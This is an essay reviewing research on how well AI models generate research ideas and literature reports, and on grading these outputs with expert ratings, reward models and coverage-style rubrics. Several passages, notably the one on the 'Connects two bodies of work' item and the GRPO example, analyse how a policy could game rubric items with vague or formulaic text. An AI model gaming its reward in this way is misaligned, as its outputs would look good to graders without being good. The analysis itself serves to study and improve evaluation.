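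A more recent experiment by Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, suggests that searching the literature can also mislead a grader. They started with early versions of 26 research ideas and paired the version that the researchers went on to carry out with a language model's single-attempt rewrite. A newer language model compared the two without seeing any results. It rated the researchers' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite more novel in 3, and was inconsistent on the rest. After it searched the literature, the count was 13 to 9. The search found similar recent work for the researchers' specific claims, while several of the rewrite's claims were too general to match anything. A vague proposal can thus look original because there is nothing definite to compare it with. Li and Chen recommend that graders treat a claim with no match as unsupported.

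The grader preferred the rewrite in 10 of the 26 pairs. Li and Chen present this as a failure, but nobody tested the rewrites, and some may have been better than what the authors did. The Stanford design is stronger because researchers carried out ideas from both groups.

The Stanford results are not a reason to dismiss the preferences of Goel and colleagues' experts. Both plans in each pair came from AI models, so a general tendency to overrate AI proposals would have affected both. But the results leave open whether the preferred plans would have led to better research. The Stanford ideas were all about prompting, where one person can test a method in a few weeks, and other fields may differ. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI papers trailed human papers more in the quality of the idea than in its execution. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested newer models on AI research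 and found the gap mainly in execution.

Checking whether a literature report's conclusion is true is the counterpart of carrying out a research idea. A grader can see that the report on school start times credits better attendance for the rise in grades, and can judge whether that explanation is plausible. To find out whether it is right, somebody would have to look at the schools' attendance records.

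Such checks are far too slow and expensive to provide a reward for every answer a model writes during training. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work. At the rates that Si and colleagues paid, payments to researchers and reviewers came to roughly $120,000, before computing costs. Automated experiments are cheaper, but *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) cites later work by the Stanford group in which training a model on the results of such experiments could make its ideas less diverse.

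## How do AI-generated ideas compare with what researchers value and pursue?

Three studies from 2026 judged ideas by standards that are easier to apply than carrying the ideas out: the opinions of scientists who had worked on the same problem, and the ideas that researchers chose to publish. None used coverage-style items to score ideas, so they do not test rubrics directly, but they show which kinds of idea language models tend to produce, and therefore which items a model could satisfy without getting better at research.

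### What scientists thought of ideas drawn from their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model reduced each paper to background facts and a central puzzle, and the researchers discarded summaries that revealed the authors' own hypotheses. In one summary, the background is that some lenders hold every member of a group of borrowers liable if one defaults, and the puzzle is why these groups repay more reliably than individuals. Twenty-six language models proposed hypotheses from the summaries alone.

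Each paper's author then received five of the AI hypotheses, selected to differ from one another, and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Participants resembled those who did not reply in age, output, citations and past use of AI. This makes response bias less of a concern, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

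To find out what makes an idea attractive, Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings of different ideas. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The preference for probable ideas was weaker in the social sciences than in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment tends to cost more.

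Scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own. A 0.1 increase in similarity (on a scale with a maximum of 1) was associated with ratings about a third of a point higher for probability and a third of a point lower for novelty. Willingness to adopt the idea also rose by 0.13 points beyond what the three quality ratings could explain. Authors know the puzzle better than any other reviewer, but they have already settled on an answer.

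Raters may be right to prefer probable ideas, because an insight has to be true and a surprising hypothesis about school start times is of little use if it is almost certainly wrong. The low weight they give novelty matters more if a developer uses willingness to adopt as a reward, because the model would learn to propose safe ideas close to what the raters already believe. Separate ratings at least let the developer choose a different balance.

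Every model proposed null hypotheses less often than people did, including two models that could search the web. A null hypothesis claims that there is no effect, relationship or difference, for example "Later start times do not change grades." People did not propose them often either. Bao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, since journals publish few null results and laboratories rarely write up their failures. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "publishable" hypotheses. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have adjusted theirs to fit the results.

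Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 39 million papers from medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The timing fits their explanation but does not show that AI caused the change.

A reluctance to propose null hypotheses could harm research reports, since the most useful conclusion is sometimes that a policy makes no difference. A rubric writer could easily add the item "Considers whether later start times have no effect on grades." This might correct part of the bias, and the writer wouldn't have to anticipate any particular insight. But the model could satisfy the item with the same sentence in every report, whether or not the evidence gives any reason to doubt the effect.

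### Can a model predict the ratings?

Language models were poor substitutes for the scientists in rating ideas. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same definitions and 9-point scale as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35. The models scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use the extremes barely helped. Simple automatic measures of novelty, such as the share of word pairs that do not appear in the summary, did about as well as guessing.

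Training on the ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had scored differently. They trained it to give a higher score to the idea the scientist preferred. A model trained to predict human preferences in this way is called a reward model. The table shows how often different systems picked the idea the scientist had rated higher, in pairs not used to train the reward model.

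| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained reward model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea alone | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two ideas | 61% | 59% | 61% |

Guessing would be right half the time, but accuracy sometimes falls below 50% because the grader often gave both ideas the same score, which counted as a wrong answer. Asking the grader to compare the ideas directly removed the ties, but its verdicts changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the ideas or reworded the question.

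Bao and colleagues also compared the reward model with human reviewers. In 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, a second reviewer agreed with the first about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The biology model's accuracy on novelty was higher, at 69%, but the two tasks are quite different. The reviewers scored whole papers, most of them about machine learning, while the reward model compared short hypotheses on a single quality. It also had the rating scientist's own hypotheses in its prompt. Since scientists rated ideas like their own as less novel, part of the model's accuracy may come from measuring how closely an idea resembles the scientist's own. A fairer test would measure how often two biologists agree about the same pair of hypotheses, which the study did not do.

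The result still shows that experts' opinions about novelty are partly predictable without a list of items. But an accuracy of 69% means that nearly one pair in three is judged wrongly, and training a policy against the reward model would give it many chances to exploit those mistakes. Bao and colleagues did not use the reward model to train a system that writes ideas.

### The habit of connecting things

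Rating ideas one at a time cannot show whether a model keeps proposing the same kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for such patterns using 11,683 papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from the natural-science journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified the main idea and about six earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine other models then each read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed an idea.

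GPT-5.4-mini sorted every idea by its motivation and by its method, with seven categories for each. A motivation might be a contradiction in the evidence, a missing explanation, an unrealistic assumption or a high cost. One motivation category covers ideas meant to connect separate literatures, theories or methods, and the matching method category covers ideas that combine or unify existing approaches.

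| Share of ideas | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivated by connecting separate work** | **12.1%** | **47.1–64.2%** |
| Machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Natural science | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| **Method combines or unifies approaches** | **5.1%** | **22.5–38.7%** |
| Machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| Natural science | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |

The wording of the ideas shows the same habit. Chen, Zhao and Cohan had GPT-5.4-mini summarize each idea in one sentence and counted the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb in 9% of human ideas and "decouple" in 2%, compared with less than 1% each for the two models' ideas. People more often than the models changed one specific part of an existing method or separated two things that others had treated as one.

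The task itself probably encouraged some of this. Giving a model six papers and asking for one idea encourages it to connect them, whereas the original researchers had not started from such a set. The main prompt also asked the models to "synthesize" the research gap. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan tried more neutral wording, the share of connecting ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52.2% to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers raised the share for both models. These tests rule out the wording as the main cause but not the set-up, because the neutral prompt still came with the same set of papers.

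The labels are also less certain than they look. Two of the researchers checked 150 of GPT-5.4-mini's labels and agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa above 0.8, but they could see the labels while deciding, which makes agreement more likely. Still, the difference between 12% and 47% is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number of labels were wrong.

The study had no experts judge which ideas were better, and an idea that connects separate work can be excellent. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly less generic than the human ones and slightly more specific about the obstacle they addressed. Yet about 47% of Claude's ideas still aimed to connect separate work. A reader who saw only one of these proposals would have no reason to object to it.

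This is a problem for a rubric item such as "Connects two bodies of work," which a rubric writer might add to reward originality because people associate unusual connections with creative research. Language models already make such connections about half the time, at least in this kind of task. Suppose a policy writes 16 proposals about school start times, 8 of which connect two literatures, and the item carries a tenth of the rubric's weight. If the proposals are otherwise equal, those 8 score 0.05 above the average and the rest score 0.05 below it. GRPO therefore pushes the policy towards the first 8 and away from the others.

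One of the 8 losing proposals might be to compare each pupil's grades in morning and afternoon classes. It fails the item because it separates two explanations instead of connecting two literatures. A winning proposal might only promise to integrate sleep science and education research into a unified framework. Training strengthens the policy's existing habit of connecting things until nearly all its proposals do so and the item no longer distinguishes between them.

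The item makes more sense for a literature report, where readers want the author to bring sources together. Even there, it should be about what the connection establishes. A vague promise is less likely to satisfy "Uses the studies of sleep and the studies of grades to estimate the effect of a later start" than "Connects research on sleep and grades," although the writer has to think of the estimate first.

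### Matching proposals with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* compared individual ideas, whereas Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared kinds of idea. It tested whether AI agents would propose the research that a field did next. The researchers collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents running on six language models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared these proposals with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

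A language model first summarizes the abstract of every paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search then finds the five most similar proposals in a group, usually of 300, written by agents with the same model and instructions. A second language model decides, heading by heading, whether any of the five is substantially the same as the paper. The score for the group is

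$$M = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(h)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

Here $H$ is the set of 2026 papers in the area, and $m_i(h)$ is 1 if at least one of the five proposals matches paper $h$ on heading $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ depends on $p_i$, the share of 2026 papers that match another closely related 2026 paper on that heading, so rarer matches count for more. In machine-learning systems, 28.3% of papers share their problem with another paper but only 4.0% share their approach, so a match on the problem has a weight of 1.8 and a match on the approach 4.6.

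Papers from the same field do not match one another closely either. The 2026 papers scored between 10.5% and 13.9% against each other, depending on the area, and the researchers call this the human level. The AI proposals averaged 18% of that level. A separate measure of whether proposals and papers cited the same sources gave 26%. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only a little.

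The agents matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches. One 2026 paper, for example, concerns language models made up of many specialized parts, called experts, which a computer with little memory has to keep loading from slow storage. The human researchers retrained the component that selects the experts to favor recently used ones. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and predicted from the user's prompt which experts to load in advance. It matched the paper's problem and motivation but not its approach or research plan. The proposal may still be good, because the score measures only how closely it matches the paper.

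### What blind reviewers thought

To examine quality separately, *IdeaTaste* recruited 11 people with peer-review experience. They assessed 96 of the AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers from a title, abstract and summary, without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews. The table gives average scores on a 0–100 scale.

| | 2026 papers | All AI proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
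|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

The AI proposals trailed the papers by only 4 points on presentation but by 20 on expected success. This fits the worry that a text can look like good research without being good research. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception. Its proposals beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though they still trailed on feasibility and expected success. There were only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

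The 20-point gap probably overstates the real difference, because the abstract of a finished paper usually includes results, while proposals can only include predictions. The abstract of the paper about loading experts, for example, states that its method increased their reuse by 26%, so a reviewer had good reason to expect success. Reviewers also labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and their suspicions may have affected their scores. The Stanford studies also found that experts' early opinions of an idea can be a poor guide to how it turns out.

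### Is agreement with researchers a good standard?

A field's next papers show what researchers chose to pursue, which may not have been the best choice. Some directions attract papers because they are fashionable or easy to fund. A proposal that departs from them for a good reason gets no credit from a matching score, just as an unforeseen insight gets none from a coverage-style rubric. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that a high matching score does not by itself mean higher quality. In its results, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave it the lowest overall rating (22.5). They gave the highest to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched far fewer.

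They used the blind reviews to check whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, and concluded that most were weaker. The evidence for this is mixed. Proposals that matched no paper scored 26 points below their human counterparts on expected success, while those that matched one scored 15 points below. But both groups trailed by 11 points in overall rating, and both scored about 45 for contribution. The reviewers seem to have considered the unmatched ideas riskier than the matched ones but no less valuable if they worked.

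In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) search for ideas that a field is unlikely to have. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring building blocks. For every combination of three blocks, they estimated how plausibly the blocks would appear together in a paper and whether any existing group of researchers has the background to propose the combination. They then selected 300 combinations that scored high on the first estimate and low on the second, and used a language model to turn each into a short proposal.

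These combinations were more varied than those Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro selected from the same blocks. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the proposals for every set, and human raters scored those from the unlikely combinations as highly, on average, as the best of the alternatives. A system that avoids what a field would do next should get a low matching score, so that score would be a bad reward for it. Artiles and colleagues' measure of plausibility still favors combinations that resemble published papers.

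Expert ratings have a related weakness. If scientists give novelty little weight and prefer ideas like their own, they may undervalue the unfamiliar ideas that a developer most wants to encourage. This affects all three studies less than it might seem. Chen, Zhao and Cohan did not use expert ratings of quality, and Bao and colleagues collected separate scores for novelty. The reviewers for *IdeaTaste* had no hypotheses of their own to defend, although they may have shared the field's general preferences.

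None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Bao and colleagues used older ones such as GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Chen, Zhao and Cohan used newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *IdeaTaste* mostly used small or inexpensive models. A stronger model might do much better, as the reviews of DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest. But progress in general ability did not bring models closer to researchers on every measure. In *IdeaTaste*, the four models released in 2026 matched fewer human ideas than the two older ones, even though the newer models might have been trained on some of the 2026 papers.

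The evidence on whether more reasoning helps is contradictory. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, covered a wider range of ideas than ordinary ones. Chen, Zhao and Cohan switched reasoning on and off in the same model and found the opposite. With reasoning on, the share of connecting ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Bao and colleagues compared different models and measured how far apart their ideas were in meaning, while Chen, Zhao and Cohan counted types of idea. The second study isolates the effect of reasoning better, but it covers only two models.

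AI systems have produced original ideas in mathematics, where they have solved famous open problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A proof is correct whether or not experts like its approach, and a computer can check it once it is in a formal language, so a developer can reward an argument that nobody anticipated. But mathematicians had already chosen the problems, so these successes are better evidence that AI systems can find new approaches than that they can choose good questions.

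That is almost the reverse of the pattern in *IdeaTaste*, where agents found the field's problems more easily than its approaches. The strength of the models may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a system working on a proof can test an approach and try another if it fails. The agents in *IdeaTaste* could search, read and revise, but could not run experiments before submitting their proposals.

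## What do experts find missing in AI-written research reports?

Specialists can check a deep-research report against what they already know, whereas nobody can be sure how good a research idea is until someone tries it. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025) did such a check in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* for their own field, oculomics, which looks in the eye for signs of general illness. They had four AI tools write a review article and chose the output of OpenAI's Deep Research, then newly released, for closer assessment. Experts and non-experts read its reviews unedited and independently of one another. The experts assessed citations, facts, structure, coherence and depth of synthesis, while the non-experts gave an overall impression.

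One reader criticized "the lack of any synthesis of the literature to generate new insights" and thought the text mostly paraphrased earlier articles. Another called it a good first draft that a mid-tier journal would probably accept. A third also wanted more synthesis and more criticism of the published work, but added that most human-written reviews of this kind lack these too and are not as good. If so, the first two readers could both be right. The article prints four selected comments and does not state how many people read the reviews, so we can't tell how common these opinions were.

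The experts also noticed errors that looked harmless to the non-experts, such as descriptions of clinical trials that do not exist. Another of the four tools, Manus, cited close to 300 papers, but it gave most of them a short, superficial summary and left many out of the reference list. A rubric that counted the studies a report mentions might have ranked Manus first.

### Complaints from the 2025 launches

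Most early critics of Deep Research concentrated on facts and sources, which are the easiest things to check. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) tested the tool on six questions whose answers the company already knew. Deep Research put Britain's excess deaths in the covid pandemic at 2,730 per million people by the end of 2023, when the correct figure was 3,473. It also produced a table that listed only 34 of a software company's 45 products and didn't indicate that any were missing. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought such omissions were harder to spot than false claims. A reader can check a claim against its reference, but the text gives no sign of details that the searches never found.

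The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, examined a sample report from OpenAI's product page. The report put the iPhone's share of the Japanese market at 69%. One of its two sources had taken its numbers from a research firm that gave 36%, and a Japanese regulator's survey gave about 47%. Evans also objected to the report's question, because smartphone "adoption" could mean sales, phones in use or time spent on them. Someone has to decide which of these the reader needs before looking up any numbers.

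In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, Kucharski, who studies epidemics, describes asking for data on antibody levels after covid vaccination. He was disappointed with the resulting table because his own group had published hundreds of such measurements, an obvious place to start. He found the accompanying text acceptable as a summary of a few papers but not as research.

In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI's new 'deep research' agent is still just a fallible tool* (2025), the lecturer Raffaele Ciriello wrote that AI can summarize but does not fully understand what is important. He relied on other people's tests, so his article is better evidence of what critics were saying in the tool's first weeks than of how often they were right. FutureSearch later found that another OpenAI model with web search did better than Deep Research. The individual errors are now dated, so it is more useful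 to ask which kinds of complaint still apply to newer systems.

### One weather pattern, two specialists

The most detailed expert comments on 2026 systems come from Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* A human-written review published in 2025 had collected 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 to three AI tools and asked for a critical synthesis organized around ten themes, such as where the air comes from and what researchers still disagree about.

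Two meteorologists then scored every theme from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A had led the human-written review. Reviewer B studies severe storms and had no part in that review. Both co-wrote the new study. The table gives their average scores for accuracy and insight.

| Tool | Articles cited | Accuracy (A) | Accuracy (B) | Insight (A) | Insight (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
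| NotebookLM | 41 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 27 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 79 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher on accuracy than on insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that both reviewers found little insight in the syntheses, which fits Reviewer B's scores but is hard to reconcile with the 4.2 that Reviewer A gave Claude Code. The reviewers gave identical scores only 24% of the time. Because the study used two reviewers, one topic and one attempt per tool, the written comments are more informative than the average scores.

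The prompt may explain part of the result. It required a source and page number for every claim and banned outside knowledge. Al Kalbani and colleagues point out that its rules penalized unsupported statements but none rewarded a justified interpretation. Under these rules, the tools produced text that was mostly accurate and cautious. A rubric made up of checkable items creates much the same incentive.

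The comments on NotebookLM's synthesis are specific enough to compare with a rubric. The five coverage-style items below are invented for this comparison and have equal weights.

| Item | Met? | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the four articles that are specifically about the plume | Yes | It also cited 25 articles that mention the plume only in passing |
| Describes where the literature agrees | Yes | It claimed "absolute consensus", which Reviewer B challenged |
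| Quotes the sources directly | Yes | One quotation came from a referee's comment, not the cited article, and the other had the wrong page number |
| Names at least three research gaps | Yes | It presented all four of its gaps as ones the articles had already named |
| States that air from Africa can pass over Spain on its way north | No | Reviewer A considered this central to the debate about the plume's origin |

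The synthesis scores 0.80, but it meets three of the items with passages that the reviewers criticized. The claim of consensus broke an explicit rule in the prompt, yet it would satisfy a grader looking for a description of agreement. The answer on research gaps does only what the item asks, and Reviewer B called it "fine, but quite uninsightful". The fifth item identifies a real weakness, but only someone who already knew what Reviewer A knew could have written it.

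Another error was that one of the three syntheses described the plume as warm and moist, although the original 1968 definition was warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles contain the same mistake. If a rubric writer had taken the description from those articles, the synthesis would have earned a point for the error.

### Six kinds of complaint

Most of these criticisms fall into six groups. A coverage-style item can reveal some of them more easily than others.

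| Complaint | Example | Would a coverage-style item reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Clinical trials that do not exist | Only where the item states the correct fact |
| Weak sources | Poor data on Japanese phones | Only if the item names a better source |
| Missing content | 11 of 45 products left out | Yes, if the rubric's writer knew about them |
| No argument | An eye review that paraphrases earlier articles | Seldom, because stating a conclusion is enough to meet the item |
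| No ranking of what matters | Passing mentions treated as important | Seldom, because a mention counts wherever it appears |
| Nothing new | Research gaps copied from the sources | Only if the writer had already thought of the new idea |

Complaints about **wrong facts** continue, although the errors have become less crude. Ong and colleagues found references to invented articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues found none in the three syntheses or five literature searches they scored, but they found wrong page numbers, wrong titles and confused terms. In one synthesis, for example, a warm air current brought cooler air. A coverage-style rubric would penalize this error only if one of its items concerned that air current. A single item requiring the absence of factual errors could cover all such mistakes, provided the grader checked each claim.

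**Weak sources** are partly due to limited access. Without a university library login, the best of the five search tools found only 42 of the 102 articles on the Spanish plume. With a login, Codex went from 42 to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Limited access also causes **missing content**, so giving a model library access may help more than training it to cover more.

The complaint about **ranking** has the clearest measurement behind it. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the three tools to decide whether each article discussed the plume substantially or only mentioned it. All three recognized the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A rubric item that checks whether a synthesis cites the 18 important articles would not have detected this, since Claude Code cited all 18 but also cited 61 of the other 84.

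A **lack of argument** is hard to capture even with rubrics designed to detect it. *RubricAtlas* (2026) derives its items from the analyses that recur in expert reports, and checks which of them an AI report completes or omits. Its score doesn't cover whether the arguments are valid, because the general rules it tested for judging this need further validation. An item such as "Explains why the studies disagree" can confirm that a report gives an explanation, but a bad explanation would usually pass.

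The evidence on **nothing new** is more favorable to the tools than the other complaints would suggest. Codex and Claude Code both inferred research gaps from what the 102 articles lacked, and several of these gaps were close to the recommendations of the human-written review, such as studying plumes that produce no storms. That review had been public for more than a year, so the underlying models may have seen it in training. If they had not, the tools drew the kind of conclusion that earlier critics found missing.

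Other 2026 studies report some of the same faults. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) found redundancy, omissions and repetitive transitions in AI-generated literature reviews. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers at first thought a push-button review "seemed competent", but using AI saved them less time and effort than they had expected.

### How common is each fault?

The largest count of faults in AI-written research reports comes from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025). The team collected about 1,000 reports from various deep-research systems. Five language models read the reports and proposed categories of failure, which the team merged and refined into 14 failure modes with help from three human experts. Fabricated content was the most common, at 19.0% of all failures, followed by gathering too little information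 (16.3%) and lack of analytical depth (11.1%).

The table roughly matches the failure modes to the six complaints. About 32% of the failures fit none of the six, and in most of these the system misunderstood the request or departed from it.

| Complaint | Closest failure modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Fabrication, failure to verify | 27.7% |
| No argument | Shallow analysis, poor rigor, failure to integrate sources | 18.3% |
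| Missing content | Too little information, narrow scope | 17.2% |
| No ranking of what matters | Redundant content, poor structure | 4.8% |
| Weak sources | None | – |
| Nothing new | None | – |

These are shares of failures, so they do not show how many reports had each fault. The empty last row doesn't mean that the reports were original. The tasks did not ask for new ideas, and the language models that proposed the categories started from examples of failures in earlier studies of AI agents. A reader looking for mistakes will also notice an invented reference more readily than a missing idea. A newer error analysis, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), identifies overload from long inputs as the dominant problem for systems that write reports.

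The OPPO team also scored the reports with checklists of three to five items per task and, separately, with RACE, the framework that includes a rating for depth. One system, Tongyi DeepResearch, passed 67.5% of its checklist items, the second-highest rate, but had the lowest depth score. This is weak evidence that checklists miss depth in particular, because across all 13 sets of published results, checklist scores correlated about as weakly with comprehensiveness (0.15) as with depth (0.16). RACE's ratings for depth and comprehensiveness correlated at 0.99, so the grader may barely have distinguished between them.

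Human comparisons separate the two qualities better. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people who had written papers on AI compared pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew, without being told who or what had written them. They made about 3,000 comparisons, voting separately on coverage, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. When AI and human reviews were compared on overall usefulness, the AI review won only 23% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

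The votes also produced chess-style ratings. GPT-5.2, the highest-rated AI system overall, trailed the human drafts by 249 points on research suggestions, 180 on structure, 155 on coverage and 29 on support for claims. On the usual chess scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 19%, 26%, 29% and 46% of games. The experts therefore preferred the human drafts most strongly for their suggestions and structure, but coverage was not far behind. The difference was clearer in a smaller trial on biology topics, where AI agents trailed by an average of 536 points on structure and 485 on suggestions, compared with 246 on coverage.

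Zhao and colleagues argue that structure and suggestions matter more to experts than coverage does, because the rankings on structure (0.99) and suggestions (0.96) correlated more strongly with the overall ranking than the ranking on coverage did (0.90). This evidence is weak because there were only ten entrants, counting the human drafts as one, so the difference comes from a few entrants changing places. Pairs of experts also agreed less about structure (64%) and suggestions (56%) than about coverage (83%).

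Language models' rankings did not reliably match the experts'. The experts ranked the human drafts first of the ten entrants on overall usefulness, but Qwen3-235B, asked the same five questions, ranked them eighth. Its rankings were closer to the experts' on coverage (0.55) than on research suggestions (0.43), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that graders do worst on synthesis. Their results for GPT-5.4, a stronger grader, do not fit that conclusion. Its rankings were closer to the experts' on structure (0.72) and suggestions (0.77) than on coverage (0.67), and furthest from them on whether citations supported the claims (0.37).

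None of those graders used an itemized rubric. The closest comparison of expert opinion with coverage items is still the one by Huang and colleagues, whose experts did not rate insight separately. A direct test would have specialists rate insight in reports that a grader had already scored item by item.

### When a good summary is enough

Many people who use deep-research tools are not looking for insight. For *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, 19 readers of the newsletter Understanding AI each submitted a difficult question from their field and received two unlabeled reports, one from OpenAI's tool and one from Google's. Seven rated OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional, and most thought a person would need at least ten hours to write something comparable. A retired architect asked for a building-code checklist for a large school. Such a checklist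 needs little beyond completeness and accuracy, so a coverage-style rubric would be a sensible way to grade it.

Other users want to provide the insight themselves. In *Is Deep Research deep?* (2025), the economist John Quiggin describes using Deep Research while writing a book about birth rates. It saved him a lot of time with unfamiliar literature and could find lines of research that his own search terms would have missed. He considered it "still just doing summarisation", but that was what he needed, since the book's argument was his own. Evans thought a specialist who could fix the mistakes might finish a couple of days' work in a couple of hours. Even Kucharski was tempted to use Deep Research to check whether he had missed anything.

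These users have good reason to want better coverage, because AI systems still leave out a lot. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deep-research systems on three sets of questions with rubrics written by experts. First drafts covered between 39% and 80% of the weighted content, depending on the system and the questions. When a simulated user pointed out one missing item, the systems added it more than 90% of the time. But in the same revision they removed or weakened between 24% and 39% of the items they had already covered, so a reader who asked for one more fact could lose several others without noticing.

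Experts sometimes choose the more complete report too. In one comparison that Zhao and colleagues describe, an expert preferred a review of measures used in medical imaging because it was broader and connected the choice of measure to risks for patients, even though the other review was better organized. In another, about the brain's dopamine system, the expert faulted the losing draft for not explaining that scientists have no unified account of how the system works. A rubric writer who knew this could have covered this important point with a single coverage-style item.

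## Can a fixed rubric include items that reward insight?

Several groups have tried to write rubric items that reward more than completeness. Some items specify insights a report should contain, some have the grader assess a quality such as depth, and some require the report to explain a relation or make a decision. These groups all fix the rubric before the model writes, unlike developers who revise rubrics during training.

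### Listing the insights

The most direct method is to ask experts to list the key insights and then count how many a report contains. ResearcherBench, a benchmark of questions about AI research, does this. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench*, experts wrote ResearcherBench's items and weighted them by importance, and the language model o3-mini checks how many each report covers.

Suppose a question has four such insights, with weights of 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and a report contains all of them except the third. Its score is

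$$\frac{0.3 + 0.25 + 0.2}{0.3 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2} = 0.75$$

This is the same calculation as for any other coverage-style rubric, so if the report also contained a fifth insight, better than the other four, it would still score 0.75. The items are probably harder to meet than items about dates and sample sizes, and the weights let experts show what matters most. But a model may meet any item that names an insight by finding the idea in something the expert published.

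Short lists of items also make the scores coarse. *DeepResearch RewardBench* grouped reports with similar scores so that they would be hard to rank. Scores within a group could differ by up to 10 points for reports from DeepResearch Bench, but by up to 30 for reports from ResearcherBench, where one or two items can make that much difference.

Another expert might also have written a different list. *RubricAtlas* sorted 3,079 Chinese financial reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and collected the questions that analysts keep asking in each type. A typical expert report addressed only 54% of the questions for its type, partly because reports differ in length and purpose. When ten AI agents were scored only on the questions addressed by the expert report behind each task, their scores rose by 10.5 points on average and their ranking changed considerably. *RubricAtlas*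 studied questions rather than insights, but one expert's list of insights is likely to be at least as personal as that expert's choice of questions.

### Asking for depth

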